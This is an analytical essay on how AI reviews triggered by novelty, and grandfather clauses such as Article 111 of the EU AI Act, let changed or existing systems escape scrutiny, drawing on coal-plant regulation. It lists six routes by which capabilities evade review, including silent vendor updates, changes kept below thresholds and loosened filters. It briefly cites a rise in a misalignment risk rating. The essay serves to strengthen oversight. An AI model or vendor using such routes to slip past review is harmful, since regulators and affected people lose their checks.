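# Grandfathered AI capabilities and the blind spots of reviews triggered by novelty

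## What starts a review of an AI system, and what an approval covers

Governments and companies review AI before they let people use it, but many of their rules require a review only when something counts as new or sufficiently changed. Such a rule is a novelty trigger. Armed forces check the legality of new weapons before fielding them. The European Union requires an assessment of certain AI systems before they first go on sale, and some AI companies decide how thoroughly to test a model based on whether it is clearly more capable than their last release. Systems that passed an earlier review usually keep their approval. A grandfather clause, if the rule has one, also exempts systems that were in use before the rule took effect.

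There are good reasons to exempt existing systems, including cost and fairness, and doing so does little harm when products don't change after review. But AI products tend to change. A vendor can replace the trained network overnight, an office can connect the product to a new database, and users can discover that it does things nobody tested. Whether any of these reopens the review depends first on what the reviewers approved.

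### Model, system and approved use

A model is a trained network. Its weights, often billions of numbers set during training, identify it. A system is a model together with its instructions, tools, filters and interface, and is what a person actually uses. A homework tutor and a program for processing insurance claims are two different systems, even if they use the same weights.

The line between model and system is less clear in practice. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It found that most official definitions descend from texts of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and that these texts grew more ambiguous as the OECD revised them. Under the paper's own test, a component of the system belongs to the model if it consists of trained parameters. The model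 therefore includes the weights and any adapter, a small set of extra weights that someone trains and attaches to a finished model. It excludes the system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of every conversation) and any database in which the system looks things up.

Filters are harder to classify. Under the test, some trained filters count as part of the model, but Sun and colleagues treat filters as parts of the system when they discuss European law. The second reading is more useful for reviews because an operator can usually change a filter without changing the model's weights.

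Under this test, an office changes the model if it trains a small adapter to make its letters more polite, but not if it rewrites its entire system prompt, even if the rewrite alters the system's behaviour far more. Product labels are little help in telling the model from the system. Sun and colleagues point out that OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and a "System Card" from GPT-4 onward, while Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers safety filtering in the product.

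An approved use is a purpose and setting for which a system has passed review. The nearest legal term in the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, is "intended purpose". The Act defines this, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The intended purpose therefore depends on what these documents say, and people may use the system differently in practice.

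An approval or a ban can apply to any of these. The AI Act has one set of duties for providers of general-purpose models and another for providers of high-risk systems. American federal agencies have assessed AI by its use. In a 2024 memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told them to examine each current or planned use of AI and ask whether its output was a principal basis for a decision or action.

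The choice of level matters because a remedy at one level can leave another unchanged. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data OpenAI had used to train its underlying model, GPT-3.5. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues observe that the ban applied to the system, while the data may already have been embedded in the model, which the remedy did not change. By contrast, when a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of a chat app, AlienChat, over obscene output in 2025, it found the fault in the app, whose components had led the underlying model to produce that output.

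### One model, two products

One clear example comes from the AI company Anthropic, which released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. According to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the more permissive safeguards on Mythos are the only difference between the two.

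Anthropic has approved this model's weights for general release with one set of safeguards, and for selected organisations with another. Whether the model is approved for general release therefore depends on the safeguards as well as the weights.

The first pair, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows most clearly how such a safeguard works. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when a user asked Fable 5 about certain topics, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The arrangement allowed the company to sell to the public a class of model that it had recently withheld. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had at first judged no existing safeguards sufficient and given only a handful of organisations access. The public version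 followed less than three months later. Its weights differed from the withheld ones, since Mythos 5 was an upgrade of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, but it was no weaker. The company found general release acceptable because of the system around the model.

Someone could therefore turn the public product into something close to the restricted one by loosening filters, and a reviewer who compared only the weights would find no change. Anthropic has already adjusted Fable 5's safeguards. It amended its account of Fable 5 in June 2026 because it had changed one group of safeguards since writing it, and the product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists a separate update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced false alarms. Neither change looks sinister, and the company disclosed both, but they show that the part of a product that justified its release can change while its name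 and weights stay the same.

### Reviews that an event starts, and reviews that the calendar starts

A novelty trigger starts a review when someone launches or modifies a product, while periodic review runs on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone knows of a change. A novelty trigger works only if someone recognises the launch or modification and reports it, and this task often falls to the vendor or the office that would bear the cost of the review.

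Many rules combine scheduled reviews with reviews triggered by events. The 2024 OMB memo required human review of AI that affects people's rights or safety at least once a year, and also whenever the AI or the setting in which people used it had changed significantly. Each review had to include new testing in real-world conditions and involve an authority with no direct part in developing or running the system. The procedure at OPM, the federal government's personnel office, also combines the two, requiring approval at each stage of a project and then a yearly review until the office retires the product.

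The White House replaced the OMB memo in 2025. According to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, the newer memo still calls for periodic human review, and for monitoring that can detect changes to AI systems after deployment. The monitoring requirement suggests that some changes would otherwise go unnoticed.

### The four parts of a novelty trigger

Every novelty trigger has to settle four things, even if its drafters don't list them separately: what gets reviewed, which event starts a review, what baseline reviewers use, and what happens to everything that already exists.

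A review may cover a model, a system or a use. Connecting an existing model to a new database won't trigger a review if the rule applies only to new models, and replacing the model may not trigger one if the rule applies only to new uses.

A review usually starts when a system is first made available or first used. Under the European Commission's text of the AI Act, "placing on the market" means first making a system or general-purpose model available in the Union, and "putting into service" means supplying a system for first use. Later sales of the same system do not start a new review. For later changes, the Act has a second triggering event, "substantial modification". Rules of this type need a change threshold, which is the size or kind of change that reopens review of something already approved.

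The baseline is the earlier model or version against which reviewers measure novelty. Under the AI Act, the baseline for a substantial modification is the provider's initial assessment. A change counts as substantial only if that assessment did not foresee or plan it and the change also either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose. A provider that plans for a wide range of updates at the start will therefore have fewer substantial modifications later. Companies often use one of their own models as the baseline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, described the model as "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which was then the most capable model Anthropic sold to the general public. A baseline defined as a company's best public model rises with each stronger release, while the AI Act's baseline stays at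 the initial assessment.

The drafters of a new rule can choose to grandfather existing systems, give them a deadline to comply, or apply the requirements to them at once. The 2024 OMB memo required agencies to bring "new or existing" AI that affected rights or safety into compliance by December 1, 2024 or stop using it. Agencies could ask for an extension of up to a year, and an agency's chief AI officer could waive particular requirements.

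### A benefits assistant, approved in 2024

In an invented example, a public agency approves an AI assistant in 2024 for staff who handle disability benefit claims. The assistant reads a claim file, summarises the medical evidence, lists missing documents and drafts a letter to the claimant. A caseworker checks the draft and decides the claim. A vendor supplies the model over the internet. The agency wrote the model's instructions, attached a searchable library of benefit rules, and added a filter that removes bank details from the drafts. The approved use is summarising and drafting for caseworkers, who make every decision.

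The agency's rule is a simple novelty trigger. It requires a review when a system is first used or significantly changed, with changes measured against the version that passed in 2024. Tools in use before the rule took effect are exempt, and there is no yearly review.

By the end of 2026, the wording of the approved use is the same, but much of the system it covers may have changed, starting with the weights. The vendor has retired the 2024 model and now offers a stronger one under the same product name. Vendors do this quickly. Anthropic's Fable, for example, went through versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in the five months from June to November 2026.

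When a system's weights change, its instructions tend to change too. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes advice to Fable 5 users that prompts carried over from earlier models are often too prescriptive, and that users should review them and perhaps remove some. Following similar advice, the agency's staff delete two pages of cautious wording, some of which may have been the reason the assistant passed its tests.

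The assistant also has more tools now. In 2024 it could search the rule library. Someone has since given it a button that sends the finished letter, and access to payment records so that caseworkers don't have to copy figures by hand.

The users have also changed. The approval names caseworkers, and in 2024 these were forty volunteers who read every file. Now four hundred people use the assistant under a daily quota, and some read only the summary. Caseworkers still formally make the decisions. But the result of the OMB test would depend on whether the assistant's output serves as a principal basis for the decision, and that may have become true without any change to the code.

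Finally, people know more about how to use the assistant. One caseworker finds that if she pastes in ten old decisions, it predicts the outcome of the next claim fairly well, and she tells her colleagues. This is an example of elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do through prompts, tools, further training or more computing time. Nobody reviewed the assistant's ability to predict outcomes, because in 2024 people hadn't thought to use it that way.

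Reviewers can also learn things that change their verdict. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour in its models from very low to low. The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. An approval given before those disclosures would rest on evidence that the reviewers themselves no longer found as reassuring.

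The 2024 OMB memo, had it applied to the assistant, would have caught some of this, because it counted changes of context as well as changes to the AI and called for a yearly look in any case. The invented agency's rule catches only what someone recognises as a significant change to the system. A risky capability can get past a rule like that in six ways, and a single vendor update may use several of them together:

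1. It predates the rule. A stricter rule arrives in 2026 for newly approved tools, and the assistant carries on under its 2024 approval.
2. Each change is too small. Every monthly update stays below the change threshold, though twenty of them add up to a different assistant.
3. It falls outside the reviewed category. The agency files the assistant under drafting software, and only software that decides claims gets the full review.
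4. The baseline moves. Reviewers stop comparing the assistant with the 2024 version and start comparing it with whatever similar offices use now, so an ability that would have stood out in 2024 looks ordinary.
5. Nobody sees the change. The vendor makes a silent update, one that it does not tell users or reviewers about.
6. The capability grows although the model does not change. The weights are the same as before, and better prompts, new tools or more computing time get more out of them.

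## Why rules spare what already exists: the arguments and the evidence

When a capability escapes review because it predates the rule, the exemption is usually deliberate. Legislators were openly exempting existing products long before AI, and they still do. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) traces the word "grandfathering" to Jim Crow voting laws. American states set high barriers to voting, then waived them for people whose grandparents had been eligible to vote, which in practice meant white people.

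Much of the evidence on what such exemptions do comes from environmental law, and the best-studied case is the American coal-fired power plant.

### Permission for the new, proof against the old

Peter Huber's *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983) explained that American regulators handle old and new risks by different procedures. Businesses can carry on with an old risk until an agency sets standards for it, but the agency screens new risks, and nobody may start without its permission. In Huber's examples, the government set standards for cars and coal but screened aircraft and nuclear plants, and the laws on chemicals and pesticides had the same split. His longer article that year, "The Old-New Division in Risk Regulation", worked through the statutes.

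When the evidence is thin, the procedure determines which side loses. In a 1980 case about benzene, the Supreme Court held that the federal workplace safety agency had to demonstrate a "significant risk" before it could tighten a standard. By contrast, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse a new food additive merely because the maker hasn't shown it to be safe. The procedures also treat cost differently. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the Court accepted a standard that the workplace agency expected to leave 15% of textile workers with a lung disease, because a stricter one would have threatened the industry. Screening laws rarely make such allowances. Huber pointed out that a maker will never submit a new pesticide, however safe, if the tests cost $20 million and the maker expects to earn $19 million from it.

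Huber complained that regulators were too hard on new things. For example, the FDA could not lawfully approve the sweetener aspartame on the ground that it was safer than saccharin, which was already on sale. He wanted agencies to compare a new product with whatever it would replace.

Huber thought Congress regulated new risks more strictly than old ones because it saw cleaning up old risks as expensive and blocking new ones as nearly free. Factory owners know what a retrofit will cost them, while people who would have benefited from a blocked product never find out. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) adds another reason, the self-interest of established firms. Strict rules for newcomers raise the cost of entering a market, so firms already in it can profit from them. An AI company whose models are already on sale would gain in the same way from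 a law that exempted those models and put its next competitor through a long review.

### The case for an exemption, and how it carries over to AI

None of this makes the five arguments for grandfathering bad, but some that hold for power plants don't hold for software.

One argument for exempting what already exists is that its owners invested under the old rules. According to Hsu (2006), defenders of the exemption for existing American plants said that democratic governments do not change the rules in the middle of the game, and that a sudden change would discourage investment. Newcomers can answer that the exemption puts them at a disadvantage. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, conclude that fairness cannot justify an exemption without significant limits. That seems right, because someone who built a plant in 1970 could fairly ask for time to earn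 the money back, but not for a permanent exemption.

With AI, the strength of a reliance claim depends on who is making it. The agency with the benefits assistant relied on being able to draft letters this way, and it arranged the work of four hundred people accordingly. It did not rely on a particular set of weights, since the vendor replaced those without asking. The agency's reliance is a good reason to give it notice and a transition period. The vendor has a weaker claim because it releases a new version every few months anyway and could use any of those releases to meet the new requirements.

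Adding a safeguard later also tends to cost more than building it in. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has put the cost of installing a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from a coal plant's exhaust, at $25 million to $150 million for a 100-megawatt boiler. Stavins accepts that controlling pollution is often cheaper at a new plant than at an old one, but he calls this a short-term view because it leaves out what owners do once they know that old plants are exempt.

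This premise mostly doesn't hold for AI that runs on the vendor's own servers. When the vendor changes a filter, every customer gets the new one. Anthropic, for example, altered some of Fable 5's safeguards in the month it released the model. It costs more to test the changed system and repair the prompts and tools that depended on its old behaviour. The coal owner's argument is stronger for weights that people have downloaded than it was for coal, because the developer can't change the copies on their computers.

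Another reason for exemptions is the hope that what already exists will go out of use on its own. In 1977 American lawmakers expected coal plants to last about 30 years, but Bialek and colleagues found that over 40% of the coal boilers active that year were still operating in 2018.

AI models are replaced much faster than boilers, so an exemption that ends when its model is retired should be close to harmless. But if the exemption is attached to a product name or an approved use, each new model inherits it. The benefits assistant, for example, was approved in 2024 but runs on weights from 2026. This is like letting a power plant owner install a bigger boiler every year and keep the legal status of the first. Whether replacing a model ends the exemption therefore matters more than how quickly models are replaced.

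Reviewers' time is also scarce. Between 2002 and 2014, permitting a new coal boiler took 496 days on average, and no agency would want to repeat that for every plant in the country. But sparing old plants directs attention to new ones, while the harm may come from the old ones. Stavins notes that old plants typically emit the vast majority of a sector's pollution. According to EPA data in Legal Planet's *EPA's Return to Bush-Era Clean Air Act Reforms* (2019), 35% of coal-fired plants had no equipment to control nitrogen oxides and 22% had none for sulphur oxides. More than 80% had higher emission rates than the government typically allowed for new plants.

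This premise holds for AI too, since few people can test these systems well. It supports ranking systems by how many people they affect and how badly they could fail. An assistant that already handles most of an agency's disability claims would often rank above a new pilot with ten users.

The last argument, which is sound, is that years of safe use are evidence of safety. Real users bring cases that no tester would have thought of. A standard statistical rule uses a clean record to estimate an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives p of roughly 3/n. So an assistant that has drafted 30,000 letters without a serious error probably makes fewer than one per 10,000 letters.

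The calculation assumes that the system stayed the same, that future claims will resemble past ones, and that somebody would have noticed an error. A vendor breaks the first assumption by changing the weights. The third is doubtful when claimants are wrongly refused a benefit and never appeal. A clean record among cooperative caseworkers is also weak evidence of what a determined fraudster could do with the same tool. Huber doubted that even physical hazards are well understood just because they are old. He wrote that people in the field lacked information about risks as old as asbestos and wood fires.

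### The coal plants that stayed

In 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to impose national emission standards on new industrial plants but not existing ones. Air quality improved less than Congress had hoped. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, a permit process for large new sources of pollution, and tightened the standards so much that new coal plants effectively needed scrubbers. An existing plant stayed exempt until its owner "modified" it in a way that increased emissions. Flatt and Connolly write in *'Grandfathered' Air Pollution Sources and Pollution Control* that people expected the exemption to be temporary.

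Whether an old plant needed a permit then depended on what counted as "modified". The EPA let owners do routine maintenance, repair and replacement without a permit, because any plant needs it. Replacing one worn boiler tube is clearly maintenance, but an owner who replaces whole assemblies of tubes, one after another, can keep a boiler running for decades past its expected life. Flatt and Connolly accuse some companies of using the exception to evade the law.

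In *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, Bushnell and Wolfram (2006) trace the dispute over what counts as routine maintenance. In 1988 the EPA decided that a Wisconsin utility's plan to overhaul several coal units was not routine, and a court agreed in 1990. In November 1999 the Justice Department sued seven utility companies and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority over work going back 15 to 20 years. It wanted the plants to install modern pollution controls or close, and it sought penalties of up to $27,500 per violation per day. The companies said they were stunned and that the government had changed the definition of maintenance after the work was done.

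They also had a reasonable argument that the rule blocked improvements. In 2000 Detroit Edison wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a design that would burn less fuel for the same power. An EPA official ruled that this was a major modification. To comply, the company agreed to hold the plant's output at its earlier level.

In 2003 the EPA, by then under President George W. Bush, tried to define routine work as work costing no more than 20% of the plant's capital cost in a year. An owner could then have spent the full value of a plant over five years without the work counting as a modification. A court later held that the 20% cutoff violated the plain language of the Act. Nash and Revesz grant that the administration's looser policy would have encouraged some useful modernisation of old plants, but object that it would also have discouraged modernisation that owners would otherwise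 have carried out.

### Duke Energy and the meaning of an increase

Even if the work counts as a change, the plant loses its exemption only if emissions go up, and there is more than one way to measure an increase. The Supreme Court addressed the measurement question in *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy* (2007, opinion available on FindLaw).

Duke ran 30 coal-fired units in North and South Carolina, all of which entered service between 1940 and 1975. Between 1988 and 2000 it replaced or redesigned 29 boiler-tube assemblies so that the units would last longer and could run for more of each day. It did not ask for permits. The government sued. It agreed during the case that none of the work had raised any unit's maximum hourly emissions, but argued that the units would run for more hours.

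A hypothetical unit emits one ton an hour and runs 5,000 hours a year. After it gets new tubes, it runs 7,000 hours a year. Its hourly emissions stay the same, but its annual emissions rise from 5,000 tons to 7,000.

The Act used one definition of "modification" for two programmes, but the EPA's regulations used a different measure for each. Emissions were measured in kilograms per hour under the 1970 standards and in tons per year under the 1980 permit regulations, which the government said Duke had broken. A federal appeals court found for Duke, holding that a single statutory definition required a single measure. The Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside. Justice Souter wrote that the 1980 regulations were plainly based on actual annual emissions, and that the appeals court could not rewrite them in the name of interpretation.

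Under the same opinion, an owner who simply runs a plant for longer has not modified it, because the regulations let companies respond to demand. But the extra hours count when a physical change made them possible.

The Court sent the case back without finding that Duke had broken the law, and left open the company's complaint that the EPA was "retroactively targeting twenty years of accepted practice". So the reliance argument, which had helped to create the exemption in 1977, was still available thirty years later as a defence for the repairs that had prolonged the exemption.

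### How a strict rule can keep a dirty plant running

In a hypothetical example, an old coal plant costs $50 million to run this year, and that cost rises by $2 million every year as parts wear out. The plant emits 10,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year. A new plant making the same electricity would cost $60 million a year, including construction spread over its life, and would emit 6,000 tons. With no rule, the owner replaces the old plant after five years, when its yearly cost reaches $60 million.

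Now the government requires scrubbers on new plants only. That adds $14 million a year to the cost of a new plant and cuts its emissions to 1,000 tons. The old plant is worth keeping until its bill reaches $74 million, which takes twelve years.

In general, if a rule adds s to the yearly cost of new equipment, and the yearly cost of the old equipment rises by g each year, the rule delays replacement by s/g years. Here that is 14/2, or seven years.

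In a third version, the rule covers old plants too. Refitting the old plant with a scrubber would add $25 million a year, far more than building one into a new plant. That raises the old plant's annual cost to $75 million, so the owner replaces it at once.

| Over the first twelve years | Old plant closes after | Total emissions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5 years | 92,000 tons | $690 million |
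| Scrubbers on new plants only | 12 years | 120,000 tons | $732 million |
| Scrubbers on all plants | At once | 12,000 tons | $888 million |

For the first twelve years, the strict rule with an exemption costs more than no rule and produces more pollution. After that, the scrubber cuts pollution by 5,000 tons a year, but it takes nearly six more years to offset the earlier excess. The option in the third row is by far the cleanest, but owners fight it because it is also by far the most expensive.

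The perverse result depends on the assumption that new plants would have been cleaner than old ones even without the rule. If the new plant had also emitted 10,000 tons, the delay would have postponed the scrubber's benefit without making pollution worse. Stavins considers it normal in environmental policy for new equipment to be cleaner.

### What the studies of real plants found

Owners do seem to behave roughly like the one in the example. The strongest recent evidence is the published version of the boiler study, *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025). According to its 2022 draft, the researchers compared grandfathered boilers with boilers subject to New Source Review, allowing for size, location and the state and federal sulphur rules that applied to each. In the published estimates, the exemption cut a boiler's chance of retiring in a given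 year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%. That implies about a 4% chance without the exemption and 1.6% with it. If those chances stayed constant, the average wait for retirement would rise from 25 years to more than 60. Exempt boilers also ran about 1,150 more hours a year.

The direction of the effect is much more reliable than the estimate of its cost. The published paper estimates the damage from the extra sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year, while the 2022 draft estimated up to $65 billion.

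Earlier studies mostly agree about plant lifetimes but disagree about pollution. Stavins reports that a 1993 study by Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue found regulation had raised the age of plants by more than 22%, but that age mostly had no significant effect on emissions. The economist Gruenspecht studied the 1981 emission standards for new cars and found a result closer to the invented example. People bought fewer new cars and kept old ones. Carbon monoxide emissions rose by about 1% over the first four years, then fell below where they would have been without the standards. The increase was brief because cars wear out fairly quickly.

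Bushnell and Wolfram tested how the fear of losing an exemption affected nearly 900 coal units at more than 300 plants. Plants that already had scrubbers had little to lose from a review, so they served as the comparison group. The others had a lot to lose, especially from 1998 to 2002, when the government was pressing its lawsuits. In one version of the 2006 analysis, the plants at risk cut capital spending by 6.1% relative to the comparison group. In other versions, the effect could not be distinguished from zero. *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012), the final paper, still reports that enforcement reduced investment in vulnerable plants, but finds no discernible effect on emissions or other inputs. The industry had warned that enforcement would make its plants less efficient, but the fuel data in the 2006 draft ruled out a decline of even 1%.

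The exemption can also be blamed for too much, because later federal rules did reach old plants. Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke call it the Act's tragic flaw, as Oren (2016) reports in *Struggling for Context*. But according to Bialek and colleagues, the acid rain programme that Congress created in 1990 came to require permits for the sulphur dioxide from all but the smallest boilers, including old ones, and a 2009 rule in effect doubled the number of permits that boilers in upwind states needed. The 2025 result is more striking because the exemption was still keeping boilers open after such rules had arrived.

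### Whether AI products create the same incentive

The delay formula gives different results for the company that makes a model and the office that uses one. A leading AI company quickly falls behind its competitors if it keeps selling an old model, so g is very large and even an expensive review would delay replacement only briefly. The pace of recent releases suggests that few such companies would keep an old model to avoid a review.

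A public agency, by contrast, has a drafting assistant that works well enough and no competitor about to take its customers. Suppose review would add $100,000 a year to the cost of a new tool, and the old tool's disadvantage grows by $20,000 a year. The agency would wait five years to replace it, until the disadvantage matched the added cost. This is the coal owner's calculation with smaller numbers, and it applies to any hospital, bank or government office whose existing system is exempt.

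Stavins lists conditions that make such exemptions more harmful, including long-lived equipment, rapid improvement in newer versions, and equipment that pollutes more as it ages. AI meets these conditions only in part. Models have short commercial lives, though the uses people build around them may last longer. Newer versions improve fast. Weights don't wear out, but attackers keep finding ways around an old system's safeguards, so the system can become more dangerous without changing.

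The most important difference from coal is that a newer AI model isn't reliably safer than an older one. It may make fewer mistakes in a disability file but be better at helping someone break into the payments database. An exemption that keeps the old model in service does harm on the first risk, as it did with coal, but may do some good on the second. Huber's proposal to compare a new product with the one it replaces is useful here, but only if reviewers make the comparison separately for each risk. He believed that new technologies were "almost uniformly safer than the old ones they replace", and nobody can assume that about AI.

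Improving an old system and calling the work maintenance is more tempting than just keeping the system. If a new approval takes a year and an update takes an afternoon, people will find reasons to describe their work as an update. Duke could replace only so many tubes before the government noticed, but a software vendor can replace nearly everything behind a product without changing what the customer sees or pays.

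The benefits agency has the same measuring problem. When it went from forty users to four hundred, its assistant may have made no more errors per letter, but it made many more in total. By analogy with the Duke regulations, hiring more caseworkers would not reopen the approval, but adding the button that sends letters automatically might, if the button is what allowed the agency to handle the extra volume.

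An office that knows of a fault in an exempt system may also leave it alone if the repair would end the exemption and trigger a review. The coal evidence supports a modest version of this worry, since vulnerable plants cut investment but their emissions did not measurably rise. A regulator could exempt safety fixes, but it would then have to decide what counts as one, and an update that closes a security hole often comes with a more capable model.

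## Systems already on the market: exemptions in the EU AI Act and in US bills

An AI product can be exempt from a rule because it is older than the rule. Whoever drafts the rule decides how long the exemption lasts. In the EU AI Act, exemptions range from four months to permanent, depending on what the product does and who uses it.

Article 111 of the Act sets these periods. The European Parliament and Council amended the article in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The regulation took effect on July 27, six days before the first of those rules would have started.

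The Act regulates high-risk systems more heavily than any others it allows. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or education, which Annex III lists. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety laws listed in Annex I already cover, such as a lift, a toy or a medical device. The rules now start on December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and on August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems.

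### What Article 111 requires of existing products

| Already on the market | Before this date | Duty under the amended Article 111 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the EU's large databases | August 2, 2027 | Comply by December 31, 2030 |
| High-risk systems in private use | December 2, 2027 (Annex III) or August 2, 2028 (Annex I) | None, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | Same dates | Comply by August 2, 2030 |
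| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Comply by August 2, 2027 |
| Systems that generate audio, images, video or text | August 2, 2026 | Mark their output by December 2, 2026 |

Paragraph 1 covers the databases that EU countries share for borders, visas, asylum and police work, which have the latest fixed deadline of all. Until then, anyone evaluating one of these databases under its founding law must take the AI Act's requirements into account.

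Under the permanent exemption in paragraph 2, the Act applies to operators of existing high-risk systems only if the systems undergo "significant changes in their designs" after the cut-off. "Operators" includes the companies that make and sell the systems and the organisations that use them. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, the cut-off was August 2, 2026, but the new text changes it to the date on which Chapter III starts to apply.

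That wording is a little imprecise, because Chapter III has several start dates. One part, on the bodies that assess products, has applied since August 2025. But the regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, refer to systems that were on the market before the "relevant provisions" applied. The sensible reading is that the cut-off for each kind of high-risk system is the day its own rules begin to apply.

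The exemption is temporary for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities. Both the provider and the authority must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not the design has changed. If the benefits agency in the earlier example were in the EU and its assistant counted as high-risk, the agency and its vendor would have until six years after the original approval to comply.

Paragraph 3 covers general-purpose models, whose rules began to apply in August 2025. Providers can rely on the EU's Code of Practice to show compliance. Those whose models were released before then have until August 2027 to comply. Most leading companies will have replaced their early 2025 models several times by that date, so the deadline matters most for older models that people have downloaded or built products on.

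The shortest period is in paragraph 4, which the 2026 amendment added. Providers of generative AI have to mark their systems' output as artificial, for example with a watermark. New systems had to do this from August 2, 2026. The Commission had proposed giving older systems until February 2, 2027 (Van Eecke and Eastwood, 2025, *European Union's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes for Companies*), but lawmakers cut the extra time from six months to four, so old and new systems have had the same duty since December 2, 2026.

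An old image generator got four months to comply, while an old hiring tool got an exemption with no end date. One explanation is that the generator takes less work to bring into compliance. A company that runs its generator on its own servers can add a watermark for every user at once, while a full assessment of a hiring tool is a much bigger job. Guidance for generators was also further along. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points to Commission guidelines on the transparency duties and a voluntary code on marking. Providers of high-risk systems were still waiting for their standards.

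### Copies sold after the cut-off

Under recital 39 of the amending regulation, a provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the cut-off can keep selling units of "the same type and model" without further obligations or certification, provided the design stays the same. If a company sold one copy of a hiring tool in 2027 and ten thousand copies of the unchanged tool in 2029, the later copies would be exempt too. A recital can't override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret articles, and this one is unusually explicit.

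The exemption is therefore more generous than the one for American coal plants. Congress exempted existing plants, but Recital 39 works as though Congress had also let companies keep building new plants from any design used before the law changed.

The exemption is easier to apply to machines than to online software, which may have only one running copy and no "units" in the ordinary sense. A vendor could argue that a customer who signs up in 2029 gets the same type and model as a customer from 2027. That seems reasonable if the vendor has not changed the design. It is harder to say how much the vendor can alter before the design counts as significantly changed.

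The recital describes this as a "grace period", although the arrangement has no end date for private users.

### Duties that apply to exempt systems anyway

On a literal reading, the exemption in paragraph 2 covers almost the whole Act. The provider of an exempt system has no duty under the Act to monitor it after sale or to report serious incidents, so authorities may be slower to learn of problems in old systems than in new ones.

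Lawmakers named one exception, Article 5, which lists prohibited practices. For example, no hiring tool, old or new, may infer employees' emotions at work from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Two more bans took effect on December 2, 2026. One covers AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. Both apply to use as well as sale, so an old "nudification" app's release date doesn't exempt someone who uses it to make such images.

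Since February 2025, the Act has also required providers and deployers to take steps to support AI literacy among their staff. Paragraph 2 names only Article 5, so its text doesn't preserve this duty for owners of old high-risk systems, though it would be strange if the duty lapsed for them.

Other laws fill part of the gap. Article 2 leaves EU rules on data protection, consumer protection and product safety in place. It also lets member states keep or pass laws that protect workers better when employers use AI. A national parliament could therefore regulate old hiring tools even though the AI Act exempts them.

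The developer of the underlying model may also have duties. A hiring tool from 2027 could run on a general-purpose model whose developer complies fully with the Act. But the developer's documents describe the model and won't show whether the tool ranks applicants fairly.

### Two identical hiring tools, followed to 2031

In an invented example, two companies use the same downloaded weights, instructions and code to build identical hiring tools that rank applicants by their CVs. The first company, Early, makes its first sale on November 2, 2027, to a supermarket chain. The second, Late, makes its first sale on January 2, 2028. The cut-off is December 2, 2027.

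Before Late can sell its tool, it has to manage the tool's risks, check its data, write technical documentation, provide for human oversight and show that the tool is accurate and robust. It also has to complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. Suppose this costs €400,000 at the start and €100,000 in each of the next four years. By the end of 2031, Late will have spent €800,000 on work that Early could skip.

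During 2029 Early signs up 300 more employers. Their copies are exempt because the supermarket bought the same design in time.

Later that year, a researcher discovers that both tools mark down people who took long breaks from work, which hurts mothers in particular. Late has to correct the fault. It may also have to report the fault, because the Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Early has neither duty under the Act. Rejected applicants could still bring a discrimination claim, but they would first have to find out how the tool had ranked them.

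Early may want to fix its tool anyway. But if it retrains the ranking component, the authorities may decide that it has significantly changed the design, and Early will then have to complete the full assessment. Under the Act, it is therefore cheapest for Early to leave the fault in place.

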